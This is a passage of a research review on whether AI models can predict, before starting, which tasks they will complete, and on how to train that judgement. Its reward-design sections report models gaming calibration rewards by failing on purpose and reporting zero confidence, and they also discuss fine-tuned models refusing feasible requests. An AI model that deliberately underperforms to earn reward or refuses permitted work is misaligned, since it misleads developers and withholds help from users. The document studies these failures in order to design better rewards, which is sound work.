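In the second experiment, the model played a contractor who was offered nine programming jobs in a row. It earned a dollar for each correct program and lost a dollar for each incorrect one. After each job it accepted, the model was told whether it had succeeded, and it could see its whole record throughout. Half the tasks were within its ability, so on average a model that accepted every job would break even, while one that accepted only the jobs it could do would earn $4.50. The 512 trials covered every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

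GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many offers it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more selective after its failures. By the fifth offer it accepted about half, the right share, and its profit rose. Its AUROC did not improve. From the start it had some ability to rank tasks by its chance of success, but that ability doesn't help a model that accepts nearly all of them.

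An assistant might therefore become suitably cautious by seeing its own record, without getting better at picking the right tasks. But even after repeated failures, every model's average forecast still stayed above 50%. A planning assistant would also struggle to collect this record, since it seldom learns whether the user managed to print the book.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose roughly rationally, given their inflated forecasts. Each model accepted contracts when its confidence was above some threshold and declined them when it was below. That threshold was higher than 50%, the break-even point for an even bet, so the models were risk-averse.

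This is a fairly weak test of rationality. Any consistent threshold between 0 and 100% fits some preferences in which more money is better, and the stakes were always one dollar. In the experiment described earlier, models kept answering almost every question even when Wang, Zhou and colleagues raised the penalty for errors. A model can act on its own forecasts without considering how much a failure would harm the user.

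The contracts also tested self-knowledge less than they seem to. Barkan and colleagues drew the tasks from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, with small adjustments for two later models. A model could therefore do well just by recognising which tasks are hard for models in general. That would be enough for a user if her assistant finds the same tasks hard as other models do.

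### Before, during and after a long task

The third experiment used 500 real software problems from the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark. Agents could make up to 70 tool calls on each problem and gave a new forecast after every call. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at distinguishing their successes from their failures after submitting a solution than after their first tool call. The researchers had expected the forecasts to improve as the agents got to know the problem.

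Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they would solve, which at first raised their AUROC, a measure of how well their confidence separated those problems from the ones they would fail. Their confidence then rose slowly on problems they would fail, and their AUROC fell below its starting value. Models that used hidden reasoning were no better at predicting whether they would succeed than models that didn't.

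Kaddour and colleagues tested three newer models on 100 harder problems from SWE-bench Pro, whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. One agent attempted each problem, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent made estimates before the work began, when it could read the code but not run or change it, and afterwards, when it reviewed the finished solution.

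| Model | Actual success | Average forecast before | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The forecasts made before the work have a slightly higher AUROC than those made after it for all three models, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The true AUROC for GPT-5.2-Codex before the work could plausibly be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.75. All three models faced the same 100 problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had faced different ones. Reviewing the finished work therefore seems to have given no clear advantage.

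Consulting several models didn't help either. For 87% of problems, all three made the same prediction before the work about whether success was more likely than not. Only 13% of those shared predictions were right, presumably because all three models overestimated the chance of success.

Kaddour and colleagues also had the second agent read the work when it was a quarter, half and three quarters done. In a result they call "cold feet", confidence fell during 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, and it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed.

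Claude's average forecast fell from 58% at the start to 37% halfway through and 17% at the end, while its true success rate was 27%. By the halfway point, its AUROC had dropped from 0.62 to 0.52, but a developer who tracked only calibration would have thought the forecasts were getting better, because Claude was now overconfident by only 10 points. Gemini was the exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

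Claude models' confidence fell here but rose in Barkan and colleagues' third experiment. Perhaps an agent becomes more confident in work it is doing itself and less confident in work it is only reading, but the two studies also used different Claude models and problems.

### Looking for bugs

When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to search for bugs before giving its estimate, overconfidence fell by 13 to 15 points. One failed solution added a missing field to a list, but a later step dropped the field again. The ordinary reviewer judged that the solution looked right and gave it an 85% chance of working, while the reviewer told to search for bugs found the problem and gave it 25%.

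A prompt like this can help by lowering every estimate by the same amount, which improves calibration for any model whose estimates are too high, or by lowering the estimates for bad solutions more than those for good ones.

The prompt lowered GPT's estimates almost equally on failures (12 points) and successes (11 points). A developer could get better calibration by statistically correcting the ordinary estimates. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points on failures and 8 on successes, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. Gemini showed a similar pattern. Neither model's difference was significant, so it is unclear whether the prompt helps models identify failures.

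An assistant can only hunt for bugs in finished work. When it has just received a request, it could instead list what might go wrong before forecasting whether it will succeed, but the study didn't test that.

### Why more information may not help

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. One task was to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. Before the work began, the agent gave a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on a setting's exact name, which would be hard to know without outside documentation. After seeing neat code that used a name for the setting, it gave 82%. The name was still the main risk, and the solution failed.

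The reviewer also shares the other agent's gaps in knowledge. If a model gets the name of a setting wrong when it writes code, it will probably make the same mistake when it checks the code, and then it can't detect the error in the finished work. The request already shows much of what a model can usefully judge, such as how many parts a task has and how unusual it is.

This slightly favors early checks, because an assistant that waits until the plan is complete may not forecast its success any better than one that forecasts at the start. It isn't evidence against making sample pages, because the user can check those herself, whereas the experiments measured the model's opinion of its own work.

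### What an AUROC near 0.6 means for one request

Suppose an assistant succeeds at 35% of tasks, as GPT-5.2-Codex did, and a developer sorts its tasks into the half with the higher forecasts and the half with the lower ones. The table shows how often it would succeed in each half. (The two middle rows assume that the forecasts for successes and for failures follow bell curves of equal width.)

| AUROC | Success in the more promising half | Success in the less promising half |
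|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35% | 35% |
| 0.62 | 43% | 27% |
| 0.85 | 59% | 11% |
| 1 | 70% | 0% |

If a model's forecasts have an AUROC of 0.62, a favorable forecast raises the estimated chance of success from 35% to 43%, and an unfavorable one lowers it to 27%. The forecast is informative, but few people would change their plans because of it.

In the earlier example, the assistant should decline when the chance of success is below 25%. Here only the least promising requests would fall below that threshold. The bottom tenth would succeed about one time in five, and declining them would save an average of 0.4 minutes per request.

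If the assistant succeeded at 80% of tasks overall, it would still succeed at about two-thirds of the tenth it rated least likely to succeed. Declining them would waste far more of users' time than it saved, so the assistant would have no reason to decline anything based on a forecast this weak. All these figures also assume that the developer has corrected for overconfidence.

Luck explains only a small part of why the predictions are weak. In the METR results described earlier, GPT-5 sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on about a third of the tasks of around two hours. If it had a 50% chance of success on each of those, a forecaster that knew the chance of success on every task would reach an AUROC of about 0.94.

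### Asking about effort instead of confidence

Asking a model about effort or ability might be more useful than asking how confident it is. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 kinds of task and then rate their answers from 1 to 10 in seven ways, including confidence, the effort the task took and their ability to do it. Ratings of effort or ability usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. On average, the type of rating that worked best for each model beat confidence by 7 to 10 points of AUROC. That overstates the benefit somewhat, because the researchers picked the best type for each model after seeing the results.

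Effort worked best for reasoning tasks, while confidence and ability worked best for factual recall. Effort was also the least over-optimistic of the three, perhaps because models more readily report that a task is hard than that they will fail at it.

Models gave those ratings after answering. In another test, on hard questions, models reflected first and could then decline to answer. The table shows their accuracy on the questions they chose to answer.

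| Model | Must answer | May decline | Reflects on confidence | Reflects on effort | Reflects on confidence, effort and ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2% | 32.2% | 35.2% | 39.4% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 44.4% | 45.7% | 46.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5% | 44.8% | 45.6% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.4% | 52.5% | 52.8% | 53.0% | 53.2% |

Reflecting on effort helped Claude a good deal more than reflecting on confidence, but it made almost no difference to GPT. Some of the gains may come from declining more questions rather than from better choices about which to decline. The study's score for these decisions doesn't rule this out, since Claude would have scored 0.84 by declining every question, more than the 0.59 it scored when reflecting on effort.

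Gemini almost never declined, even though its ratings before answering gave some indication of which answers would be wrong. As with GPT-4.1 and the contracts, a model can make a partly useful forecast and not act on it. A developer may therefore do better to collect the model's rating and apply the threshold in ordinary code.

### Whether the forecasts are about the model itself

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour on nine tests and compared their answers with predictions about "capable AI agents in general". The general predictions matched each model's behaviour just as well as its predictions about itself.

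Eight of the nine tests were about behavior, such as whether a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects. The ninth was about ability, and asked models to predict their accuracy in different academic subjects after seeing the questions. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.43 when models predicted their own accuracy and 0.40 when they predicted the accuracy of AI agents in general. The average of other models' predictions about themselves had a higher correlation, 0.62, perhaps partly because averaging removes noise. Other models' actual accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.83.

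This agrees with Kadavath and colleagues' earlier finding that P(IK) mostly tracked how hard a question was for any model. It also suggests that a developer who wants to know whether an assistant can lay out long illustrated books may learn more from how similar models have done at it than from asking the assistant. If she does ask, it may be better to ask how AI agents in general would do, because naming the model in the question raised the accuracy it predicted.

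### Watching what models choose

A model's stated confidence might also understate what it can detect, since models learn from human text how people talk about confidence. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) used a method from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can skip a trial they are unsure of. In his delegate game, a model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen, trying to get as many right as possible for the team. Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions, so he knew which it could answer.

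A model that can detect its own uncertainty should pass on the questions it would get wrong. Many models did so slightly more often than chance. After Ackerman accounted for visible signs of difficulty, such as a question's topic and length, the highest correlation between a model's choices and its earlier results was 0.3, where 1 is perfect. Only one of the 17 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, led its team to a higher score than the better of the two players would have scored alone. It did this on two of the four sets of questions, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points.

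The models relied heavily on how hard a question looked, and nearly 30% of the cues that predicted their choices were misleading. For example, several models were more likely to skip questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. An assistant with the same habit might agree to write a family history because it sounds like ordinary writing, and decline to make a spreadsheet it could easily have made.

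Models also differed in how readily they gave up a question. OpenAI's models tended to answer too often, and some models rarely delegated even when the teammate had been right every time. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an earlier report on the game, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered too few questions themselves. The pattern was much the same when there was no teammate and the model could pass instead, so it probably depends more on each model's general tendency to answer than on its assessment of the teammate.

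### Research, physical tasks and time

Planning a family history is more like research than fixing a bug. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied five open models on questions that took an average of 14 to 32 steps, most of which involved long web searches. The models stated their confidence at every step. The average AUROC was no higher than 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 at 90% of the way, then rose to 0.85 when the model finished.

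Li and colleagues attribute the late jump to changes of direction. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one such change, with an average of 8.5 per run. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, the last of which led it to the right man. The early confidence figures applied to approaches that it later abandoned. A forecast made before any work has the same weakness, because the assistant doesn't yet know which approach it will end up using.

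The final forecasts were much better than the reviews of finished code in Kaddour and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that a researcher who finds the right headmaster can confirm that the person fits every clue, whereas code can look right and still fail. A family history is probably harder to judge than the headmaster search but easier than code, because missing pages are easy to spot but wrong facts are not.

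Agents that carry out physical tasks also overestimate their chances of success. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models on such tasks, and before starting, the models generally predicted near-complete success. Their judgements afterwards were more accurate but also more confident, so they remained overconfident.

AI agents tend to overestimate how long tasks will take them. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three recent agents how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, including programming, web research and editing documents. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 for Claude Fable 5.1, 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and most were too high. Overestimates like these do users little harm, for example when a result expected in 15 minutes arrives after six.

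In a preliminary study of two models, reading the documentation or exploring the working environment first did not consistently make the time forecasts more accurate, so the benefit of extra information is doubtful here too.

### Whether newer models forecast better

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, some of them several times. No published study appears to have measured how well the strongest models of late 2026 can tell, before starting, which long tasks they will complete and which they will fail. The evidence on how models' predictions are changing is therefore indirect, and it differs between calibration and discrimination.

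Calibration does seem to improve with capability, partly because more capable models succeed more often, which brings their results closer to their optimistic forecasts. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared three open models on 100 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. GLM-5.2, by far the largest, was overconfident by 13 points, and the two small models by 22 and 38. Their average forecasts were similar, at about 86%, 77% and 80%, but their actual success rates varied more, at 73%, 55% and 42%. Most of GLM-5.2's advantage in calibration therefore came from its higher success rate.

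GLM-5.2's forecasts for individual tasks were still not very useful. They had a Brier score of 0.21, and forecasting the model's average success rate of 73% for every task would have done slightly better, with a score of about 0.20 or lower.

There is less evidence that discrimination is improving. Claude models improved in Barkan and colleagues' first experiment, and newer models did somewhat better in the delegate game, though still not well. On the four tests that allowed a comparison, Blandfort and Pawar found no significant difference between small models and a stronger group that included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.32 for the small models and 0.36 for the stronger group. A small improvement is still possible.

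The best evidence that models' predictions are improving comes from their forecasts of how long tasks will take. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, April 2026) reported that models overestimated the length of their tasks by a factor of four to seven. In an early AgentTime experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 guessed about an hour and a half for almost every task, while the three newer agents' forecasts were roughly proportional to the time the tasks actually took. These studies used different tasks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. A model that can judge how long a task will take may also still be unable to tell whether it will succeed.

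Training a model on the outcomes of its own runs may improve its forecasts, as greater capability can. When Hathidara (2026) trained a small agent this way in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, the AUROC of its step-by-step confidence rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85.

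## How can models be trained to judge feasibility in advance?

A developer can train a model to judge feasibility by having it attempt many tasks, labeling each task with the result, and training the model to predict those labels from the request alone. The developer must then test the predictions against what the trained model can do, because training may change its abilities and make the earlier labels out of date.

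Waiting for larger models may not be enough to get ones that recognise impossible tasks. When Cheng and colleagues removed essential tools from tasks, larger Qwen3.5 models recognised more of the impossible ones, but the largest Llama 3.1 model recognised fewer than a mid-sized one. The two families probably differ because their developers trained them differently.

Nearly all the training experiments use short questions with known answers, or simulated games and shops, so any estimate of how well the same methods would work for a family history is partly guesswork.

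### Teaching models to refuse

Early work taught models to refuse particular kinds of request. In 2024, alongside the benchmark described earlier, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, training them further on example requests and answers. For the roughly 7.5% of requests that the original model could not carry out, they replaced the answers with refusals.

After training on examples with selected answers replaced, LLaMA-2-7B refused 73.5% of infeasible requests, compared with 13% after training on the unaltered examples. Replacing the same share of answers at random raised the figure only to 14%, so the gain depended on which answers were replaced. Selective replacement also made the model less useful. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred LLaMA-2-7B's answers to a reference model's 44% of the time, down from 55%. Over-refusal explains little of this drop, since refusals of feasible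 requests rose only from 7.0% to 8.1%.

A model trained to refuse flight bookings will probably keep refusing them after its developer adds a booking tool. This training also teaches a model little about tasks it can do only some of the time, such as the illustrated book. The labels for those tasks have to come from the model's own results.

### From attempts to labels

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained six open models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to decide, before answering a question, whether to solve it themselves or delegate it to a stronger system. The questions were maths problems, from primary-school to competition level, and multiple-choice science questions with about ten options each.

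Each model first attempted every question five times to produce the labels. A maths question counted as solvable if any of the five answers was right. A science question needed at least three right answers, because multiple-choice answers are easier to guess than open-ended ones.

These rules define "solvable" very differently. The table shows how often each rule would label a task solvable, given the model's chance of success in a single attempt.

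| Chance of success per attempt | Any of five succeeds | At least three of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 94% | 33% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 77% |

The any-of-five rule labels a task solvable 67% of the time even if the model solves it in only 20% of attempts. That makes sense for a system that can try five times and check the results. But a user who asks for a family history and gets only one attempt has an 80% chance of getting a failed one. In the earlier cost example, the assistant should have declined any task with less than a 25% chance of success, which would include this one.

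The choice of rule made little difference to how well training worked. On maths, scores stayed between 0.78 and 0.82 when Yang and colleagues varied the number of attempts, and reached 0.83 when they required three correct answers out of five. Developers can therefore choose the rule that suits their users. They can also train the model to predict the fraction of successful attempts, as Kadavath and colleagues did with 30 answers per question, and set the threshold later.

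Five attempts give a noisy label. Two sets of five attempts by the same unchanged model would disagree on about 5% of questions.

### Imitation or reward

Yang and colleagues compared two ways of training on these labels. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce a target text. They tried three kinds of target: the verdict alone, the verdict after an explanation the model itself had written once told the label, and the verdict after an explanation from a much larger model.

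In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own explanation and verdict and receives a reward of +1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. It does this 16 times for each question, and training makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely. For example, if the right verdict is to delegate and four of the 16 responses choose it, the average reward is −0.5, so each correct response is 1.5 above average and each wrong one is 0.5 below.

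If all 16 responses agree, none scores above average and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens often with a model that tends to judge questions solvable. Training therefore began with questions on which the untrained model had given both verdicts. For Qwen3-8B, these were only 165 of the 2,260 maths questions. Without this warm-up, the trained model still chose to solve 484 of the 490 test questions.

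The next table gives averages over the six models. For each verdict, the F1 score combines how often the verdict was right with the share of questions that should have received it and did. The table reports the average of the two verdicts' scores, where 1 is perfect. "Ability kept" is accuracy at solving the questions after training, as a share of accuracy before training.

| Training | F1, maths | Ability kept, maths | F1, science | Ability kept, science |
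|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 100% | 0.48 | 100% |
| Verdict only | 0.48 | 33.7% | 0.39 | 19.9% |
| Verdict with own explanation | 0.71 | 88.4% | 0.61 | 87.6% |
| Verdict with larger model's explanation | 0.71 | 90.5% | 0.62 | 82.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.82 | 100.8% | 0.64 | 102.0% |

Training on verdicts alone left four of the six models with between 2% and 13% of their maths ability, while the two larger Qwen models kept 84% and 89%. Perhaps the other four had learned to give a short verdict even when a question needed a worked solution.

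The comparison was somewhat unfair to supervised fine-tuning because it used a learning rate ten times higher, which changed the models more at each step. In a follow-up with the two smallest Qwen models, the researchers tried lower rates and several methods designed to protect existing abilities. One of these methods, which trains only a small set of added weights, kept about 99% to 100% of the models' ability. But the best supervised scores on maths were 0.73 and 0.75, compared with 0.84 and 0.85 for reinforcement learning. The gaps were smaller on science, with 0.60 against 0.66 for one model and 0.65 against 0.67 for the other.

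Reinforcement learning also had less of an advantage in larger models. With Qwen3-14B, the largest model tested, it scored 0.75 on maths, against 0.73 for training on bare verdicts. On science it scored 0.57, against 0.61 for training on the model's own explanations. Everyday assistants run on much larger models, so it is uncertain which method would suit them best.

### Testing the changed model

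Training a model to judge feasibility can damage its ability to do the task, and a developer who tested only against the original labels could miss this. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to say only whether it could answer science questions, its score against the original labels kept rising while its ability to answer the questions collapsed. They then had the trained model attempt the questions again and made new labels from the results. Its score against the new labels fell because it had learned to predict which questions it could answer before the training.

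With reinforcement learning, both scores rose together. Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model has started getting some questions right and others wrong, so the researchers also compared the label for each maths and programming question before and after training. 4.5% of the labels had changed, slightly less than the 5.4% they would expect from chance alone.

The same check makes sense whenever a developer updates the model or its tools, since either could make the old labels wrong.

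### What the trained models learned

Some of the improvement on maths may come from recognising which source a question belongs to. The maths set mixed easy exercises with very hard competition problems, so a model could do fairly well by delegating most of the hard ones. To measure this effect, Yang and colleagues shuffled each model's verdicts within each source. Qwen3-4B scored 0.51 before training and 0.80 after, and its shuffled verdicts still scored 0.70. Knowing roughly how often to delegate in each source could therefore account for about two-thirds of its gain. The rest came from telling apart questions within the same source, which the other five models also did to varying degrees.

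What the models learned carried over to other subjects, though unevenly. After training on science alone, the two smallest Qwen models scored 0.79 and 0.78 on maths, almost as high as after training on maths. After training on maths alone, they scored 0.63 and 0.51 on science. On 722 Python problems, which are not much like either subject, the best scores rose from 0.36 to 0.64 for one model and from 0.41 to 0.63 for the other.

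The models' behaviour on programming problems changed after maths training. Before training, they delegated at most two of the 722 problems. Afterwards, the smallest model chose to solve 95% of an easy group and 11% of a hard group. It could solve 67% and 8%, so it remained overconfident about the easy ones.

Earlier results suggested that models' forecasts mostly reflect how hard a task is for any model. Yang and colleagues found better evidence of self-knowledge. They measured how often each model solved each programming problem, and did the same for OLMoE, an unrelated model. When they controlled for OLMoE's success, a trained model's verdicts still had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with its own success. When they controlled for the trained model's own success instead, the correlation with OLMoE's was only 0.04 to 0.09. The correlations are modest, and a comparison model with more similar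 strengths might have explained more of the verdicts.

Instead of training the model, a developer could have it answer a question several times and measure how often the answers agree. The table compares the F1 scores.

| Model and subject | Trained judgement before answering | Agreement among 5 answers | Agreement among 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| OLMo2-7B, maths | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
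| Qwen3-4B, science | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| OLMo2-7B, science | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The trained judgement did better than agreement between attempts on maths, but clearly worse on science. Agreement may suit the science questions because their labels also depended on whether most of five attempts chose the same correct option.

Sampling several answers is a reasonable way to check whether an assistant can handle a quick question. It doesn't help when a user first asks for a family history book, because the assistant would have to make the book five times without knowing what the user wants in it. A model trained to judge feasibility needs only the request, and Qwen3-4B took an average of 0.4 seconds to make this judgement on maths problems.

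A model can judge its own limits accurately and still not know whether declining will help. Yang and colleagues also trained a small model to pass science questions to a larger one, at a cost. The small model failed on 49.1% of questions. The larger model could make up 29.9 percentage points of that, and both failed on the remaining 19.2 points. In this version, the reward for delegating was the larger model's success rate minus the cost of calling it, so delegating increased the expected reward only if the larger model was likely to do better by more than that cost. An assistant that sends a user elsewhere has the same reason to consider whether anyone else could make her book.

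### Rewarding honest probabilities

A yes-or-no verdict applies the same threshold for everyone. If the assistant instead gives its probability of success, a developer can set one threshold for declining a task and another for warning the user. The reward must then be based on a proper scoring rule, which gives the assistant the highest expected score when it reports its actual estimate.

The Brier score, or squared error, is a proper scoring rule, which means a model minimizes its expected error by reporting its true chance of success. Suppose that chance is 0.3. If the model reports 0.3, its squared error is 0.49 when it succeeds and 0.09 when it fails, for an average of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21.

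| Reported chance | Error if it succeeds | Error if it fails | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Suppose a model has a 0.3 chance of completing a task, and success counts as 1 and failure as 0. If it reports a chance of c, its expected squared error is 0.21 + (c − 0.3)², which is lowest when c is 0.3. If training used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead, the average error would be 0.42 for reporting 0.3 and only 0.30 for reporting 0, so the model would learn to predict certain failure.

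A proper scoring rule can still fail when the same training also affects how well the model does the task. A model can get an error of zero by predicting failure and then failing on purpose, while honestly attempting a task with a 0.3 chance of success gives an expected error of 0.21, even if the model forecasts that chance accurately. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this problem in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. When they rewarded a small model only for its Brier score, its accuracy on four sets of questions fell almost to zero. Some models trained with flawed rewards answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

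Adding a reward for correct answers can remove the incentive to fail on purpose. If a correct answer earns 1 and the squared error in the model's stated confidence is subtracted, a model that honestly reports its chance p of being correct earns p − p(1 − p), or p², on average. When p is 0.3, that is 0.09, which is more than the zero it would earn by failing on purpose. But if the squared error counts double, the average becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%, so the model again does better by giving up on hard questions.

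In Yang and colleagues' main experiment, the model could not increase its reward by failing, because its labels were fixed before training and its reward depended only on its verdict. But those labels could go out of date. Rewards based on live outcomes stay current, but a developer has to design them so that failing deliberately never increases the reward.

### Confidence when a model has tools

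Tools can distort a model's confidence, and the effect depends on the tool. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, January 2026) compared a small model's average confidence in its wrong answers with and without tools. On factual questions, it was 88% without tools and 95% after training to use web search. On competition maths, it was 97% without tools and 87% after training to run code.

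According to the researchers, this happens because code often produces an error message when something is wrong, while a search nearly always returns something. The model may then treat having searched as a reason to trust its answer. An assistant that searches for advice on printing family histories could likewise become more confident without learning anything about whether it can make one.

Xuan and colleagues tested several rewards for training models that search to state their confidence more accurately. These are the results for the smallest model on the factual questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

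| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 22.3% | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| Correctness minus a third of squared error | 44.5% | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Margin reward | 45.5% | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The second row looks impressive except for accuracy, which fell by almost half. The researchers take this as a sign that the model was gaming the reward. It can earn reward by giving up on a question and reporting zero confidence, because that forecast is then perfect and easy to tell apart from the others.

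Tan and colleagues proved that this reward never makes deliberate failure advantageous, and they saw little or no loss of accuracy when they used it on the same 3-billion-parameter model. The two results may be compatible. The average benefit of an honest attempt is p², where p is the chance of success. For a question with a 10% chance, that is only 0.01, so training on hard questions could easily fail to detect it.

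The margin reward strengthens the incentive. A correct answer earns at least 1 even if the model reported no confidence, and a wrong answer earns at most 0. The method kept accuracy up and reduced overconfidence, but the model's confidence was still off by 30 points on average.

The models stated their confidence with their answers rather than in advance. The experiments also tested only models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, on short-answer questions and maths. The findings are more useful for choosing a reward than for estimating how well an assistant could predict its success on a long project.

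### Forecasting a long task from its first step

Hathidara trained a small agent to forecast its success on longer tasks. At every step, the agent chose an action and estimated the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. After the attempt ended, Hathidara labeled each step with the final outcome and rewarded the agent for forecasts with a low squared error against that label. A sensible-looking step in a failed attempt therefore counted as a failure.

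The large rise in AUROC mentioned earlier came from recorded attempts and partly reflects how far along each attempt was. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output did better than the trained agent in two of the three environments.

Forecasts made at the first step avoid that problem. In live training on simulated household tasks, the AUROC of the agent's first forecast rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, depending on the version of the reward. The agent made this forecast after choosing its first action but before seeing the result, so it had learned to recognise from the start some of the tasks it would fail. It succeeded at about 20% of tasks both before and after training, so the better forecasts did not come from giving up more often.

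Training did not clearly improve the agent's ability to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Its AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards. In a second environment, a text adventure game, it did improve at this over the first few steps. This weakness matters less for a check before planning than for monitoring, because no attempt exists yet and the user first needs to know whether the task is within reach.

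The calibration error in the agent's confidence also fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of that gain came from learning that success was rare, which doesn't help an agent choose between tasks.

*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a reward aimed at this problem. The target for each answer depends on how it compares with the model's other answers, both to the same question and to different ones. The method also rewards the model for abstaining at several levels of risk, so the same confidence score can earn a reward at one level but not at another. A model that gave every question the same score would gain nothing from these comparisons.

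### Training for planning conversations

No published study appears to have trained an assistant to both judge feasibility and ask the user questions in the same conversation. The design below is inferred from experiments that tested its parts separately.

The training label for the assistant's first reply should come from what eventually happens. Since this depends on details the user has not yet given, a developer could run the same opening request with many simulated users who want different things. Suppose ten users ask for a family history. Six want a short book, and the assistant completes five of these. Four want a long book, and it completes none. The right forecast at the start is 50%. After the assistant asks about length, the forecast becomes 83% for a short book or 0% for a long one. An assistant trained on such conversations could learn to give an honest first estimate and to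 ask about length early.

Some training methods already use later results to score earlier turns. *CollabLLM* (2025) judges a reply by simulating how the rest of the conversation might go. *UserRL* (2025) tests a scheme that credits each turn with the rewards that follow it, giving less weight to more distant ones. For a feasibility check, that discount should be small, because a warning would help most in the first turn. If the credit shrinks by 10% per turn, the first of 12 turns receives only 31% of the final reward or penalty.

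The reward also needs a penalty for how much effort the user spends. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) scores a conversation from 0 to 1 by how well the task went, then subtracts a penalty of at most 0.01 based on the number of turns and the amount of text. That may be enough to discourage rambling, but if declining scored 0, an assistant would still score higher on average by attempting any task with more than about a 1% chance of success.

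A larger penalty on every conversation would also discourage useful questions. It would be better to mainly penalize wasted effort. In the earlier example, an infeasible task wasted 20 minutes and a wrong refusal lost 60. If success earns a reward of 1 and declining immediately earns 0, the penalty for a wasted 20-minute conversation should therefore be 1/3. Going ahead then has a higher expected reward than declining when the chance of success is above 25%, the same threshold as before. If the penalty grows in proportion to the minutes wasted, admitting a problem after one minute loses only 1/60, so the assistant also has a reason to speak up as soon as it finds one.

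Training should include many different sets of tools. If the assistant never has an email tool in training, it may learn that it can't send email instead of learning to check whether it can. The same request should appear both with and without the tool, so that the right reply depends on which tools the assistant has.

Cheng and colleagues built their test with a procedure that could supply such pairs. They ran three strong models on 2,327 tasks, found the tools that every successful run had used, and removed them. This produced 1,036 tasks that should be impossible. Two people checked 283 of them and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible. The method works only when the agent has a fixed list of tools, since an agent with a web browser might find another way to do the task. A developer should keep a few tools out of training and use them in the final test, to see whether the assistant has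 learned to check its configuration.

She might get some of the benefit without training. Cheng and colleagues also had one model plan each task and another carry it out. Their best pair went ahead with 2.6% of the impossible tasks, compared with 23.5% for the best model working alone. This may be because the planner had to list what the task required before anything ran. These figures cover only impossible tasks, so they don't show how many feasible tasks the planners stopped.

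Simulated users would have to behave enough like real ones. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), training on whole simulated conversations consistently matched or beat training on single replies only when the simulator was human-like enough. To help a model learn to judge feasibility, the simulated users would also need to change their minds, leave out important details and sometimes give up.

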